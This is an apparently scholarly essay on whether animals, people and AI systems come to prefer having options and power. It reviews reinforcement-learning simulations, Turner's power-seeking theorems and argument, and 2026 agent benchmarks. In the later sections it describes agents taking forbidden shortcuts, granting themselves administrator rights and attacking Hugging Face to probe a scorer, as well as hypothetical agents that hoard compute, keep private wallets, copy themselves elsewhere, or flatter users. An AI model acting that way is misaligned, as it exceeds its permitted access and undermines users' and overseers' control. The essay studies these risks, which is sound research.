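In *Born to Choose*, Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010) argue that people are born with a desire for control. An animal that didn't believe it could change anything would have little reason to face even a small challenge. A belief in control should therefore help an animal survive, and so should a liking for choices, because choices strengthen that belief.

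Much of their evidence concerns what happens when animals and people lose control over their situation. Holding a rodent still doesn't directly injure it, but its heart rate and stress hormones rise and it can develop stomach ulcers. Among captive animals, species that range widely in the wild tend to pace more and lose more of their young. Four-month-old babies who had learned that their own behaviour brought a reward became upset when the rewards no longer depended on it, even though the rewards kept coming.

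Each of these findings has another explanation. A rodent may panic when held because predators hold their prey, and wide-ranging species may need the space itself. The babies had just learned to expect their actions to work, so they reacted to the loss of something learned. Four months is also long enough to learn that affecting the world is useful.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) recounts psychologists' argument that curiosity does not come only from learning that it leads to rewards such as food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. A cue that appeals to an animal only because it predicts food loses its appeal once the food stops, but the chance to explore stays appealing. The evidence on choice is thinner, because habit could still explain why adults keep seeking choices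 that bring them nothing.

Upbringing also affects the desire for control. Ly and colleagues describe how young primates that could control when they received pleasant things later coped more actively with stress, while others that received them regardless of their actions became more anxious and explored less in new places. Leotti and colleagues accept that experience can change how much a person wants control, so the evidence fits an inborn tendency that experience strengthens or weakens, but it also fits a preference that almost every animal learns early.

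### How a genome could build in the preference

A genome could attach a reward to some bodily signal that accompanies choice, such as several possible movements competing for selection in the striatum. It could instead attach a penalty to being unable to move. Or it could leave rewards alone and set the learning rule so that animals come to overrate what they choose, as in Cockburn and colleagues' account.

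An animal that learned the value of a second exit only from experience would first have to be trapped without one, and might die. This is a reason for evolution to favor an inborn preference for having options. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, in which a creature that fully understood the world would do best to want only descendants. Real creatures don't understand it that well, so evolution favors those that also value intermediate steps, such as eating.

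### Simulated animals that play with boxes

Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a search problem. In their simulations a fitness function scores an agent's whole life, while a reward function drives its learning during that life, and the two need not match. They looked for

r* = argmax E[F(h)]

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns with reward function r in a randomly drawn environment, F(h) is its fitness, and E is the average over many such lives. The best reward function, r*, is the one with the highest average fitness. Singh and colleagues found it by testing many candidates, without mutation or breeding, so "evolution" here means only selection by fitness.

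The first environment was a grid of 36 cells, divided into four rooms, with a box in two of the four corners. The boxes' positions stayed fixed throughout an agent's life but differed between lives. A closed box contained food, which escaped one step after the box opened, so the agent had to eat immediately. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of meals.

The agents used Q-learning. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a value to every combination of hunger and box states. The table compares the best of them with the best one that rewarded only eating, for agents that lived 10,000 steps.

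| Situation | Best reward function | Best that paid only for eating |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, other box open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other box open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other box closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, no box just opened | −0.01 to −0.05 | −0.005 |

The best reward function gave agents a reward for opening a box, which by itself adds nothing to fitness. It also gave more than twice as much reward for eating when the other box was open. Agents with this reward function moved back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed again.

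In another version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The best reward function still favoured opening boxes. The agents spent their early lives playing with empty boxes, so they already knew how to open them when food appeared. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents spent too little time eating.

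A second environment had three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors, and the agent could see it only when standing on it. This time the reward function could combine a reward for eating with a reward of 1 − 1/c for taking an action, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place. The agent earns 0 for repeating an action immediately and 0.9 for repeating it after ten steps.

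| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating worms got stuck, because it planned as if worms would be where it had found them before. The best reward function gave about six times as much reward for an action the agent had not taken for ten steps as for eating a worm, which led the agent to search the corridors systematically.

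These results are good evidence that selection for one thing can produce a lasting reward for another. They don't show that it produces a reward for having options. The search could not have found such a reward, because the researchers did not include the number of available choices among the features a reward function could use.

The corridor result may still explain some animal behaviour that looks like option-seeking. Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, describe an experiment in which capuchin monkeys picked between two icons with the same average payoff but different risks. An icon shrank while a monkey ignored it and would eventually vanish. The monkeys periodically picked the icon they liked less, which kept it on the screen. Englund and Cronin interpret this as the monkeys valuing choice, but a built-in reward for returning to neglected things would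 produce the same behaviour.

### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

An agent rewarded only for eating worms can eat fewer of them than an agent that is also rewarded for something else. In a companion paper, *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that the extra reward makes up for what the agent can't do. They tested this in the same corridors, now with the worm in plain view, by varying how many steps ahead the agent could plan. Reaching the worm could take up to eight steps of planning. The extra reward didn't help agents that planned eight or more steps ahead, or agents that couldn't plan at all, which moved randomly whatever their rewards were. It helped agents in between a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two steps further.

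The most useful reward depended on the agent's limitation. In one grid, two cells in a dark room looked identical to the agent, so its predictions there were wrong. The best reward function penalized being in places that the agent predicted badly. Agents with this reward took the longer route around the room and ate about 0.090 worms per step. Agents rewarded only for eating kept entering the dark room and leaving on the same side, and ate about 0.014 worms per step. Since the better reward made agents avoid an available route, selection can also make agents averse to some options.

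Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that a reward for eating would have been enough if their agents had lived long enough in an unchanging world and used a learning method sure to find the best behaviour. Other rewards helped because the agents' lives were short enough for early mistakes to matter.

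The argument weakens the inference from animals to very capable AI systems. If animals like choice because they can't work out in advance which choices will matter, a system that plans better benefits less from liking choice. But current AI systems have limits too, and their developers already compensate with extra rewards, such as bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states.

### Simulated evolution of unequal learning

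Evolution could also act on the learning rule. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2024) simulated populations of 1,000 agents that each chose between two slot machines at a time for 160 trials. Each agent had a "genome" of five numbers. Two were its learning rates for outcomes better and worse than expected, one set how consistently it chose the machine it estimated to be better, and two governed its tendency to repeat or switch choices regardless of results. After each generation, the 5% of agents that had picked the better machine least often left no descendants, and the top 5% left two each. Hoxha and colleagues ran this for 200 generations and repeated the simulation 100 times for each environment.

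The table shows how often the surviving population learned more from good surprises than from bad ones.

| Environment | Chance of a win on the two machines | Runs that favoured good surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25% and 75% | 100% |
| Hard to tell apart | 45% and 55% | 100% |
| Poor | 5% and 55% | 100% |
| Rich | 45% and 95% | 36% |
| Machines swap once | – | 84% to 100% |
| Machines swap 7 times | – | 52% to 96% |
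| Machines swap 31 times | – | 0% |

The ranges cover different ways of timing the swaps. The tendency to repeat earlier choices regardless of results evolved much less reliably, and whenever the machines swapped, the agents evolved the opposite tendency.

Hoxha and colleagues explain the bias towards good news as noise cancellation. The bias exaggerates the difference between the two machines, so a run of bad luck is less likely to drive an agent away from the better one. We can roughly check this with the earlier formula for a learner's long-run estimate, where a is the learning rate for gains and b is the learning rate for losses. The true difference between the machines is 0.50 in all three cases below.

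| Environment | Estimated gap with a = 0.3, b = 0.1 | Estimated gap with a = 0.1, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (5% and 55%) | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Standard (25% and 75%) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rich (45% and 95%) | 0.27 | 0.65 |

The formula agrees with the simulation at both extremes, where learning more from the rarer outcome widens the gap. It doesn't explain the standard environment, where every population favoured good news even though either bias narrows the gap. The advantage probably comes from the low learning rate for losses, which keeps the agent from abandoning the better machine after a few misses. When the machines swap often, a loss is a sign that the better machine has changed, and an agent that ignores losses falls behind.

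The simulation offers a plausible reason why people would be born with a learning rule that favours good news about their own choices. It doesn't show whether the ancestral environment resembled a slot machine with low payoffs or one whose payoffs kept changing. The agents also had fixed learning rates, and the evolved asymmetry may compensate for that. A learner whose steps shrink as evidence builds up, like the Bayesian learners in Godara's simulations, can ignore a late run of bad luck without any bias. Because every trial was a free choice, the simulation also can't show whether evolution would make learning unequal only for chosen actions, or whether such agents would give up reward for the chance to choose.

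Schubert and colleagues' networks, trained through reward on slot machines, showed a similar pattern. Hoxha and colleagues take this agreement to support the idea that training a neural network resembles evolution more than one animal's experience. If they are right, an evolved bias in people is some evidence about trained networks, provided the networks face similar problems and have similar limits.

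### Empowerment, a reward for options that developers install

Some researchers have written option-seeking into artificial agents on purpose. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a single measure of how good a situation is that would suit any creature. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more places it can go, money gives a person more opportunities, and in the board game Othello a player with more available moves usually stands better. Their measure is the amount of information an agent can send from its actions to its own later sensations:

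empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of n actions, S is what the agent senses after taking them, and I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much S reveals about A. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose among the possible sequences. When every sequence leads reliably to a particular result that the agent can recognise, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results.

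Suppose an agent on a grid must move to a neighbouring cell at each step, and diagonal moves are allowed. On open floor it can reach 8 cells, so it has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2³ = 8. Beside a wall it can reach 5 cells and has about 2.3 bits, and in a corner it can reach 3 and has about 1.6. If wind alone determined where it landed, it would have 0 bits, even with eight moves to pick from. Two actions that lead to the same cell count once. The mixed room in Mistry and Liljeholm's casino has an empowerment of 0.7 bits, the same as its instrumental divergence.

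An agent rewarded for empowerment would leave the corner for the open floor even if it had nothing to do there. Klyubin and colleagues give a similar example of a creature that lives in the dark and can make a flash that its own eyes detect. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash had no use. The rewarded agent would also be indifferent to how bad its options were, unlike the cautious people in Munuera and colleagues' experiment. Eight cells would give it 3 bits of empowerment over one step even if seven contained traps.

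Klyubin and colleagues suggest that something like empowerment may guide real animals, because a species adapts slowly when selection acts only through death, and a signal available at every moment would speed evolution up. In their simulations, though, they used empowerment as the fitness score when evolving an agent's sensors, so they selected for control themselves. Their work shows that a reward for having options is easy to define and that an agent can pursue it for its own sake. Developers decide whether a deployed system has such a reward, so they would know if it did.

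### How much a genome can specify

An inborn reward for control requires the genome to specify a way to detect control, or something that goes with it. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that this is hard because a brain learns most of its concepts during life, and they form in places that the genome can't predict. Researchers find it hard to locate the concept of a tree in a trained neural network, even with full access to it. To hardcode a fear of death, the genome would have to specify, before a person was born, how to find that person's concept of death and attach fear to it. Turner concludes that the genome can't hardcode many human values and biases, and that they must come largely from learning with fairly simple built-in rewards.

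"Having options" looks like a concept of this kind. It covers an unlocked door, money in the bank and an unanswered job offer, which have nothing in common that a simple detector could pick up. If Turner is right, people must learn to value options in general, and the second condition is more likely to hold. But his argument doesn't apply to the learning rule. The genome could easily specify a rule under which people learn more from gains than from losses, because such a rule requires no concepts.

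The neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes starts from much the same premise but leaves more room for inborn drives. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits the genome specifies in detail. The smaller part has its own crude senses and supplies rewards and other signals that train the rest. This means the genome doesn't have to encode the concept of a spider, for example. Circuits in the brainstem might react to anything small that scuttles, and the learning part would then discover that spiders, pictures of spiders and talk of spiders tend to go with that reaction.

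A drive for control could work in the same way if it started from something the brainstem can detect. Being held still is a good candidate, which is consistent with the stress that rodents show when restrained. Two pictures on a screen are a much poorer candidate, so the preference for a free choice would have to develop from a cruder drive through learning. On this account, the preference is partly inborn and partly learned.

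The two accounts lead to different expectations about AI. If human motives come mostly from general-purpose learning with simple rewards, an AI system that learns from similar rewards in a similar world could develop similar motives, including a preference for having options. If they depend on a set of specific drives in the brainstem, an AI system will lack those motives unless its developers include corresponding rewards or it learns the motives elsewhere, such as from human writing. Byrnes's account seems to fit the evidence on restraint and infants better, while Turner's seems to fit better with how surprisingly general the human preference for options is. Neither is supported by an experiment that isolates the preference for choice, so inferences from brains to AI should not rely heavily on either.

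### What plays evolution's part in AI development

Developers do for AI systems some of what evolution did for animals. They write a reward function, train a system on it, look at what the system does, and revise the reward. Singh and colleagues' search works the same way, except that a fitness function judges the results instead of people. Other methods automate part of this process. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjust an agent's reward function while the agent is still learning, so that it better serves the designer's goal. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) builds on the same framework, in which the best extra reward is the one that most improves the agent's score on the original reward.

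Developers may also select among whole models by training several versions, keeping the one that does best on their tests, and building the next one from it or by the same method. This selection is much coarser than in simulated evolution. Hoxha and colleagues evaluated 200,000 agents in a single run, while a company can afford few full-scale training runs of its largest models. Selection among so few candidates could favour a mild taste for options only if that taste visibly raised test scores, and a taste that lowered scores would tend to count against a model.

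If training plays the role of evolution, as Hoxha and colleagues suggest, it makes much finer adjustments than evolution does. A genome is fixed before the brain learns its concepts and can't encode where they will form, so Turner thinks it can't attach preferences to them. Training continues to adjust a network's parameters after the network has formed its concepts, so it could attach a preference to the general idea of having options. Whether it would do so depends on what the training tasks reward, just as the boxes and the worms determined which extra rewards helped Singh and colleagues' agents.

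## Agents rewarded on many tasks where resources help

Developers train many current agents on a mix of tasks, such as fixing software, analysing data and administering computers. Extra computing power, money or access helps with many of these tasks. Training on such a mix might produce agents that gather resources even when they have no use for them. This could happen even if the reward function doesn't reward having options and nothing inflates the agents' value estimates.

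Alex Turner, who doubts that a genome can specify most human values, made this case in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* (2024). He also posted it on the AI Alignment Forum as TurnTrout.

### From a useful means to a preference

Turner's argument has six steps:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and on their own.
2. Doing so will strengthen behaviour that completes tasks reliably, and the behaviour will carry over to new situations.
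3. Many tasks involve gaining power. (His examples include computing power, money and extra copies of the AI system.)
4. The AI system will complete those tasks by gaining power.
5. Training will therefore reward the system, again and again, for actions that gain power.
6. The parts of the network that training strengthens in this way may favour gaining power for the system's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

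He concludes that the system will seek power for itself when it can. He has called step 6 "likely" in one place and given it "a decent chance" in another.

The steps before that one are plausible, and simple agents already show some of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes agents that played hide-and-seek and earned points only for hiding or for finding the hiders. The hiders learned to lock movable blocks into barriers, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over them. Because these objects helped the agents win, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have gathered blocks in a game where blocks were useless.

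Step 6 depends on the fact that when developers use reward to adjust a policy directly, a high score makes every action in the attempt more likely. Suppose an agent reserves ten machines for an experiment that needs eight, two machines crash, and the experiment succeeds. Training strengthens whatever computation led the agent to reserve ten. That computation might amount to "machines sometimes crash, so reserve spares when a crash would matter" or to "reserve more machines than the task needs". Both lead to the same action and score, so the score can't favour one over the other.

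In the closest animal result, some of Perdue and colleagues' monkeys kept a weak preference for choosing after rounds in which choosing had been useful. If Turner is right, AI training and animal learning share a cause of this preference that doesn't depend on dopamine or unequal learning rates. Any learner that repeats what came before reward could acquire the preference if having options often helped it.

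### Spare capacity "just in case"

Turner imagines an AI agent with a weak version of the preference. It tends to reserve some extra compute for its experiments "just in case". It negotiates so aggressively for its user that it damages relationships it will need later. It moves a little of the money it earns online into a Bitcoin wallet of its own. Apart from the wallet, each of these decisions could be an innocent mistake, and Turner describes the pattern as more of a statistical bias. He considers this version annoying and wasteful but not dangerous.

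In the strong version, the agent copies itself to other machines in case something happens to the original. In its written reasoning, it might present this as a service to the user, who would suffer if the agent went offline. Turner compares this to motivated reasoning in people, and adds that such an agent might believe its aims match the user's. It would find a reason to take a little more whenever it had the chance, without needing a long-term plan against anyone.

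He supports the argument by comparing it with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of. Flattery wins approval on many kinds of question, so training strengthens whatever produces flattery, and the chatbot ends up echoing its users' beliefs as well as answering their questions.

The comparison supports the early steps better than the last one. Human raters often prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training directly rewards flattery. It rewards acquiring spare machines only when they help complete the task. A closer parallel to step 6 would be a chatbot that kept flattering in settings where flattery had never been rewarded.

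Turner makes two predictions about agentic systems, meaning AI systems that act on their own over many steps:

- People will find it easier to steer these systems towards seeking power than towards other goals.
- The systems will seek power in situations unlike their training, but in ways that don't look like part of a larger plan.

He expects both to hold for systems built within three years, so by about 2027. He admits the predictions are vague, but would count their failure as at least some evidence against him.

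### Theorems about optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The theorems assume that the agent already follows the best possible policy for its reward function.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three places, in any of which it can settle permanently. These four possible final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the agent cares mostly about the long run. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible assignments, and a place in the room has it in the other 18. Entering the room is therefore optimal for 75% of the assignments, even though none of them rewards the agent for having options.

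Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount, V*(s) is the total discounted reward from s under the best policy, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still affect, and the factor in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. In the example, shutdown has a power of 2.5, the average of the four rewards. The doorway has a power of 3.75, because the best of the three places is worth 4 in three quarters of cases and 3 in the rest.

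All of this value is instrumental. The agent enters the room because the place with the highest reward is probably there, and once it has settled in that place, it has no reason to keep the other two available. Turner's 2024 argument is instead about how reward changes a network during training, and it predicts that an agent will gather resources even where its reward function makes this pointless. Either the theorems or the 2024 argument could be true while the other is false.

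*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extended the result in 2022 to agents that don't follow an optimal policy, including some that learn from their environment. That brings the theorems closer to trained systems, but they are still about how often an agent's decisions would favour power if its target were changed in various ways.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can learn little about real agents by counting reward functions in this way. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had nine states in the example above, the best of the twelve final states would be in Dreamland 75% of the time. By the same reasoning, most reward functions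 would then lead the agent to Dreamland. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make agents safe. But if a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. The many other crimes he could commit against her don't make him more likely to commit one, although they increase the number of possible value systems that favour crime. The same may be true of an AI system that learns its values in a reasonably well-chosen environment.

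Tarsney (2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*) is more sympathetic. He proves that, for agents that maximise expected utility, power is useful for most final goals in several precise senses. But he also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, which limits how much the first result predicts. He thinks it predicts more for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

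These criticisms mostly don't apply to the 2024 argument, because it doesn't start from randomly chosen goals. It instead proposes that repeated rewards for gaining resources could make a trained agent's values differ from the intended ones. The argument therefore depends much more than the theorems do on which tasks developers use in training.

### Whether "intrinsic" adds anything

The writer Gwern commented on Turner's post that he saw no difference between the proposed drive and ordinary instrumental behaviour. He argued that an agent handling a huge variety of tasks for many users should keep some savings and buy a little extra compute, even if it can't say what they are for. People buy insurance and add checks to new code for the same reason. Gwern thought an agent without this prudence would give up whenever something cost more than expected, and so would be useless.

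He also thought both of Turner's predictions had already come true for this ordinary reason. Language models are easy to steer in general, and much of what they do follows useful rules of thumb that aren't part of any larger plan. If he is right, confirming the predictions would not show that an agent values power for its own sake.

Gwern also argued that every purposeful agent has parts that act without a purpose of their own. A muscle contracts in response to a signal, not for a reason, but the movement still serves the person's aims. Similarly, some part of a network might "want" resources unconditionally while the agent as a whole uses them only as a means.

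According to another commenter's paraphrase, Turner replied that this was the opposite of his claim. In his view, the strengthened parts of the network are pieces of the machinery that makes the whole agent desire power, not agents with desires of their own. The agent simply seeks power, and these parts don't serve a wider plan that calls for it.

Gwern is right that a surplus alone doesn't show an intrinsic preference. But the test of the two thrifty neighbours, which removes every use for the savings, also works for AI agents. Suppose a spare machine costs $20, and there is a 5% chance that the main machine will fail, which would cost the user $1,000. The spare saves $50 on average, so a prudent agent reserves it. Now suppose the provider guarantees an instant free replacement, and the agent has good reason to believe the guarantee. The spare then saves nothing, so only an agent with an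 intrinsic preference or an overgrown habit keeps reserving it.

Who holds the surplus, and for how long, also matters. A prudent agent would keep it in the user's account and would have no reason to hold it after the job is done. Gwern's defence applies much better to the extra compute in Turner's example than to the private Bitcoin wallet, because money the user can't reach doesn't insure the user.

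Developers may not see this difference during training. Turner notes that they can score a task's results or the agent's methods, but an agent that gains power temporarily for the user may take the same actions as one that gains it for itself. He would like to find a training signal based on activity inside the network, which might differ between the two agents. Until someone develops one, tasks in which surplus resources are useless are the most direct test.

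### Broad training as a cause and as a cure

Training on many tasks could make an agent more likely to value resources. If one task rewards fixing a program, another winning a negotiation and a third finishing an analysis, resources help with all three. Having more resources is then linked to reward more consistently than any single goal is, so an agent that learns what tends to come before reward could learn to value resources.

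Thorstad describes a small example of training that turned a means into an end. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to pursue keys as well as chests. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. This fits step 6 well, since the agent kept gathering keys after they stopped being useful. But the agent was very simple, and it had learned only one game, in which it never needed to tell the value of a key from the value of a chest.

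Broad training can teach that difference, because it includes tasks in which extra resources don't help. Whether the agent learns it depends on what it can tell about each task and on whether extra resources ever lower its score. Suppose that in 30% of tasks a spare machine determines whether the agent succeeds, and in the other 70% it makes no difference. The agent scores 1 for success and 0 for failure.

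| Training conditions | Gain from a spare where it is needed | Gain from a spare elsewhere | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't tell the tasks apart | 0.30 on average | 0.30 on average | Always reserve a spare |
| It can tell them apart, and spares are free | 1 | 0 | Reserve where needed, with no lesson elsewhere |
| It can tell them apart, and a spare costs 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | Reserve only where needed |

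Of the realistic cases, the middle row is the most favourable to Turner's argument. In 70% of tasks, the score neither rewards nor penalises reserving a spare. The agent's behaviour in those tasks depends on how it behaved before training and on how far it generalises what it learned from the other 30%. Some generalisation is likely, because the same parameters control its behaviour in every task. The bottom row shows why the penalty for surplus resources matters so much.

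One feature of current training works against the middle row. Developers usually state each task's goal in the prompt, and an agent can often work out from this what the task needs. A rule such as "get what this task requires" then scores at least as well as "get as much as possible" on every task, and better wherever a surplus lowers the score. The agent with the keys was given no such statement of its goal. An agent that is given one may still learn to get as much as possible, since the two rules often score the same when a surplus does no harm.

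Thorstad argues that misplaced goals become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments. He thinks a system trained on text covering nearly all of human knowledge is unlikely to confuse keys with chests. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it replied that doing so would miss the point of the game.

GPT-4o's answer shows that it can describe the right behaviour, but observing it over hundreds of moves in a game would give stronger evidence. Pretraining on text might also encourage hoarding, since a model can learn people's motives for it from what they write. Thorstad's argument is most convincing for dramatic errors, such as ignoring the chests. A developer might never notice a much smaller mistake, such as a habit of reserving ten machines instead of eight.

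### What models do when extra resources are useless

Two benchmarks from 2026 are relevant to Turner's second prediction, though neither was designed to test it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came closest to making a surplus useless while leaving it available. It tested ten language models as agents in simulated computer workspaces. Each of its seven tasks had an official solution and a shortcut, such as moving another team's cloud credits to cover a budget gap or running a job under an account with higher privileges.

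The experiment varied whether the shortcut was allowed, whether it would help, and whether the official route was open, with 210 runs of each version. The table's counts for the two versions that allowed the shortcut are calculated from the reported percentage-point differences.

| Shortcut | Official route | Runs that used the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | Open | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 37 (17.6%) |
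| Permitted and useful | Open | 17 (8.1%) |
| Permitted but useless | Open | 1 (0.5%) |

When the shortcut was permitted but useless, the models almost never took it. This fits Gwern's account better than Turner's, because an agent that gathered power for its own sake would have had no reason to avoid a useless shortcut. Other details point to instrumental behaviour. A review of the runs supported 83 of the 86 cases of shortcut use across all versions, and in 74 of those 83 the model tried the official route first. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

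A low rate doesn't rule out a weak preference. If the runs were independent, one case in 210 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 2.6%. They were not fully independent, since ten models each did the same seven tasks three times. The benchmark also recorded whether a model crossed a particular line, such as making an unauthorised transfer, so it would miss many small excesses like Turner's two extra machines. Several of the shortcuts involved tampering with controls, which a model might avoid even if it would take a harmless surplus.

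Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. If training on many tasks where resources help were enough to produce the behaviour, we might expect it to appear more evenly across models, since developers presumably train them all on somewhat similar tasks. But developers don't publish the details of their training mixes, so this is weak evidence.

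Stating the limits in the prompt helps a lot, but a model that knows a rule may still break it. In a follow-up on the two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official route and used the three tasks with the most shortcuts. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report problems instead of breaking the rules cut this to 4 of 18, and so did a clear statement of the relevant rule in the prompt. In one of the remaining cases, the model acknowledged that transfers were outside the standard procedure and then made one anyway.

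The other benchmark, *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), measured how often models take more than a task requires. Seven models acted as administrators of a Linux computer, with ten tasks in a row and 2,800 tasks in total. One task was to create a user account that could only read certain files. A model that also gave itself permanent administrator rights would count as seeking power. A language model judged the records, and people then checked the cases it flagged.

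Azarm and colleagues confirmed 40 cases, about 1.4% of tasks. The rate varied by model, from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They attribute part of Gemini's figure to confusion, because it often finished its task and then started on the next one in the queue without instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes went back to repair earlier tasks, openly explaining that its pass rate had fallen below the 70% it needed to avoid termination. Neither behavior looks much like a desire for resources, since Gemini seems to have misread the scope of its job and Claude was trying to meet a stated requirement.

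The models that took the most steps on a task sought power in 8.7% of cases, compared with 1.0% for those that took the fewest. This would make sense if models seek more access when they are stuck, though Azarm and colleagues suggest that confusion may explain the trend for Gemini. An intrinsic preference for access should also appear on easy tasks, where getting extra access takes little effort and nothing goes wrong.

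The design leaves both accounts open, however. Azarm and colleagues picked tasks in which extra power was unnecessary but would have brought some advantage, so even a confirmed case could be the prudence Gwern described. They also told the judge not to flag unneeded administrator commands if using them was standard practice. That rule is sensible for a safety benchmark, but it excludes the routine surplus Turner had in mind. Runs of ten short tasks may also be too brief for small excesses to add up.

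There is even less evidence on Turner's first prediction. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and expand its role, the judge flagged power-seeking in all 40 runs. The model was easy to steer towards power, but it may be just as easy to steer towards frugality or caution, and the prediction is about the difference in how easily it can be steered towards each. A fair test would give a model equally strong instructions, or equal amounts of extra training, towards several goals and compare how far each one moved its behaviour. No published study seems to have done this.

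In 2026 AI agents also exceeded the scope of their tasks outside benchmarks. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly to want to understand how an automated scorer worked. This motive was instrumental, since the agents expected the knowledge to help them get a passing score. The incident shows that agents can go far beyond their task without valuing access for its own sake. It also weakens the case for counting such incidents as support for Turner's second prediction, because hundreds of agents were working together towards a shared aim, whereas he expected power-seeking without a larger plan.

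It is easier to identify an apparent motive from an incident report than to explain how training produced it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. With that access, they could check whether the models had been rewarded for gathering more than they needed, as Turner's argument requires.

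## Language models trained on human writing

A language model could learn to seek options without ever being rewarded. In pretraining it learns to predict text written by people, who often preferred to choose for themselves. A model that predicts their writing well may reproduce that preference.

### How prediction could copy the preference

Pretraining scores a model on the probability, q, that it gave to each piece of text that actually came next. The penalty is −log q, so confident mistakes cost the most. Suppose the training text contained many accounts of people who faced a free choice and a forced one with equal payoffs, and that 64% of them took the free choice, as Munuera and colleagues' participants did. If the model gives the free choice a probability of q, its average penalty is

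−0.64 log q − 0.36 log(1 − q)

| Probability the model gives to the free choice | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.64 | 0.653 |
| 0.90 | 0.896 |

The penalty is lowest when q is 0.64. A model that gave the two options equal probability would score worse than one that matched the human preference, even though the formula has no term for options or rewards. If a model with q at 0.64 later acts by sampling from its own predictions, it will take the free choice 64% of the time.

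Most of what people write about choice is in novels, complaints about bosses, advice columns and arguments about freedom, and only a little is in papers on choice experiments. People may write more about choices they lost than about choices they didn't care for, which could exaggerate the preference for having options.

A language model that copies people would pick up their preference for having a choice whether that preference is innate or learned, as long as people wrote about it. The evidence from pigeons and the dopamine system would then be irrelevant to this argument. The argument also applies only to systems that learn from human text, so it gives no reason to expect option-seeking in a chess program.

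A language model can predict a preference without acting on it. A model that continues a story about a prisoner will probably have the prisoner look for a way out. The important question is whether the assistant that developers build from the model acts on such preferences in its own decisions.

### Biases copied from reports of human behaviour

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily models adopt human preferences that have no good reason behind them. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchanged one for one. They added that people favoured one of them and would take 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, for example. (Half of the 400 sessions had the preference the other way round.)

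The models then gave their own preferences between a lottery and a safe amount. The lottery paid 10 coins in one of two currencies, with a 50% chance of each. The safe amount was 10, 8 or 5 coins in one of those currencies. Comparing the answers for safe amounts in each currency separated a preference for one currency from a dislike of risk.

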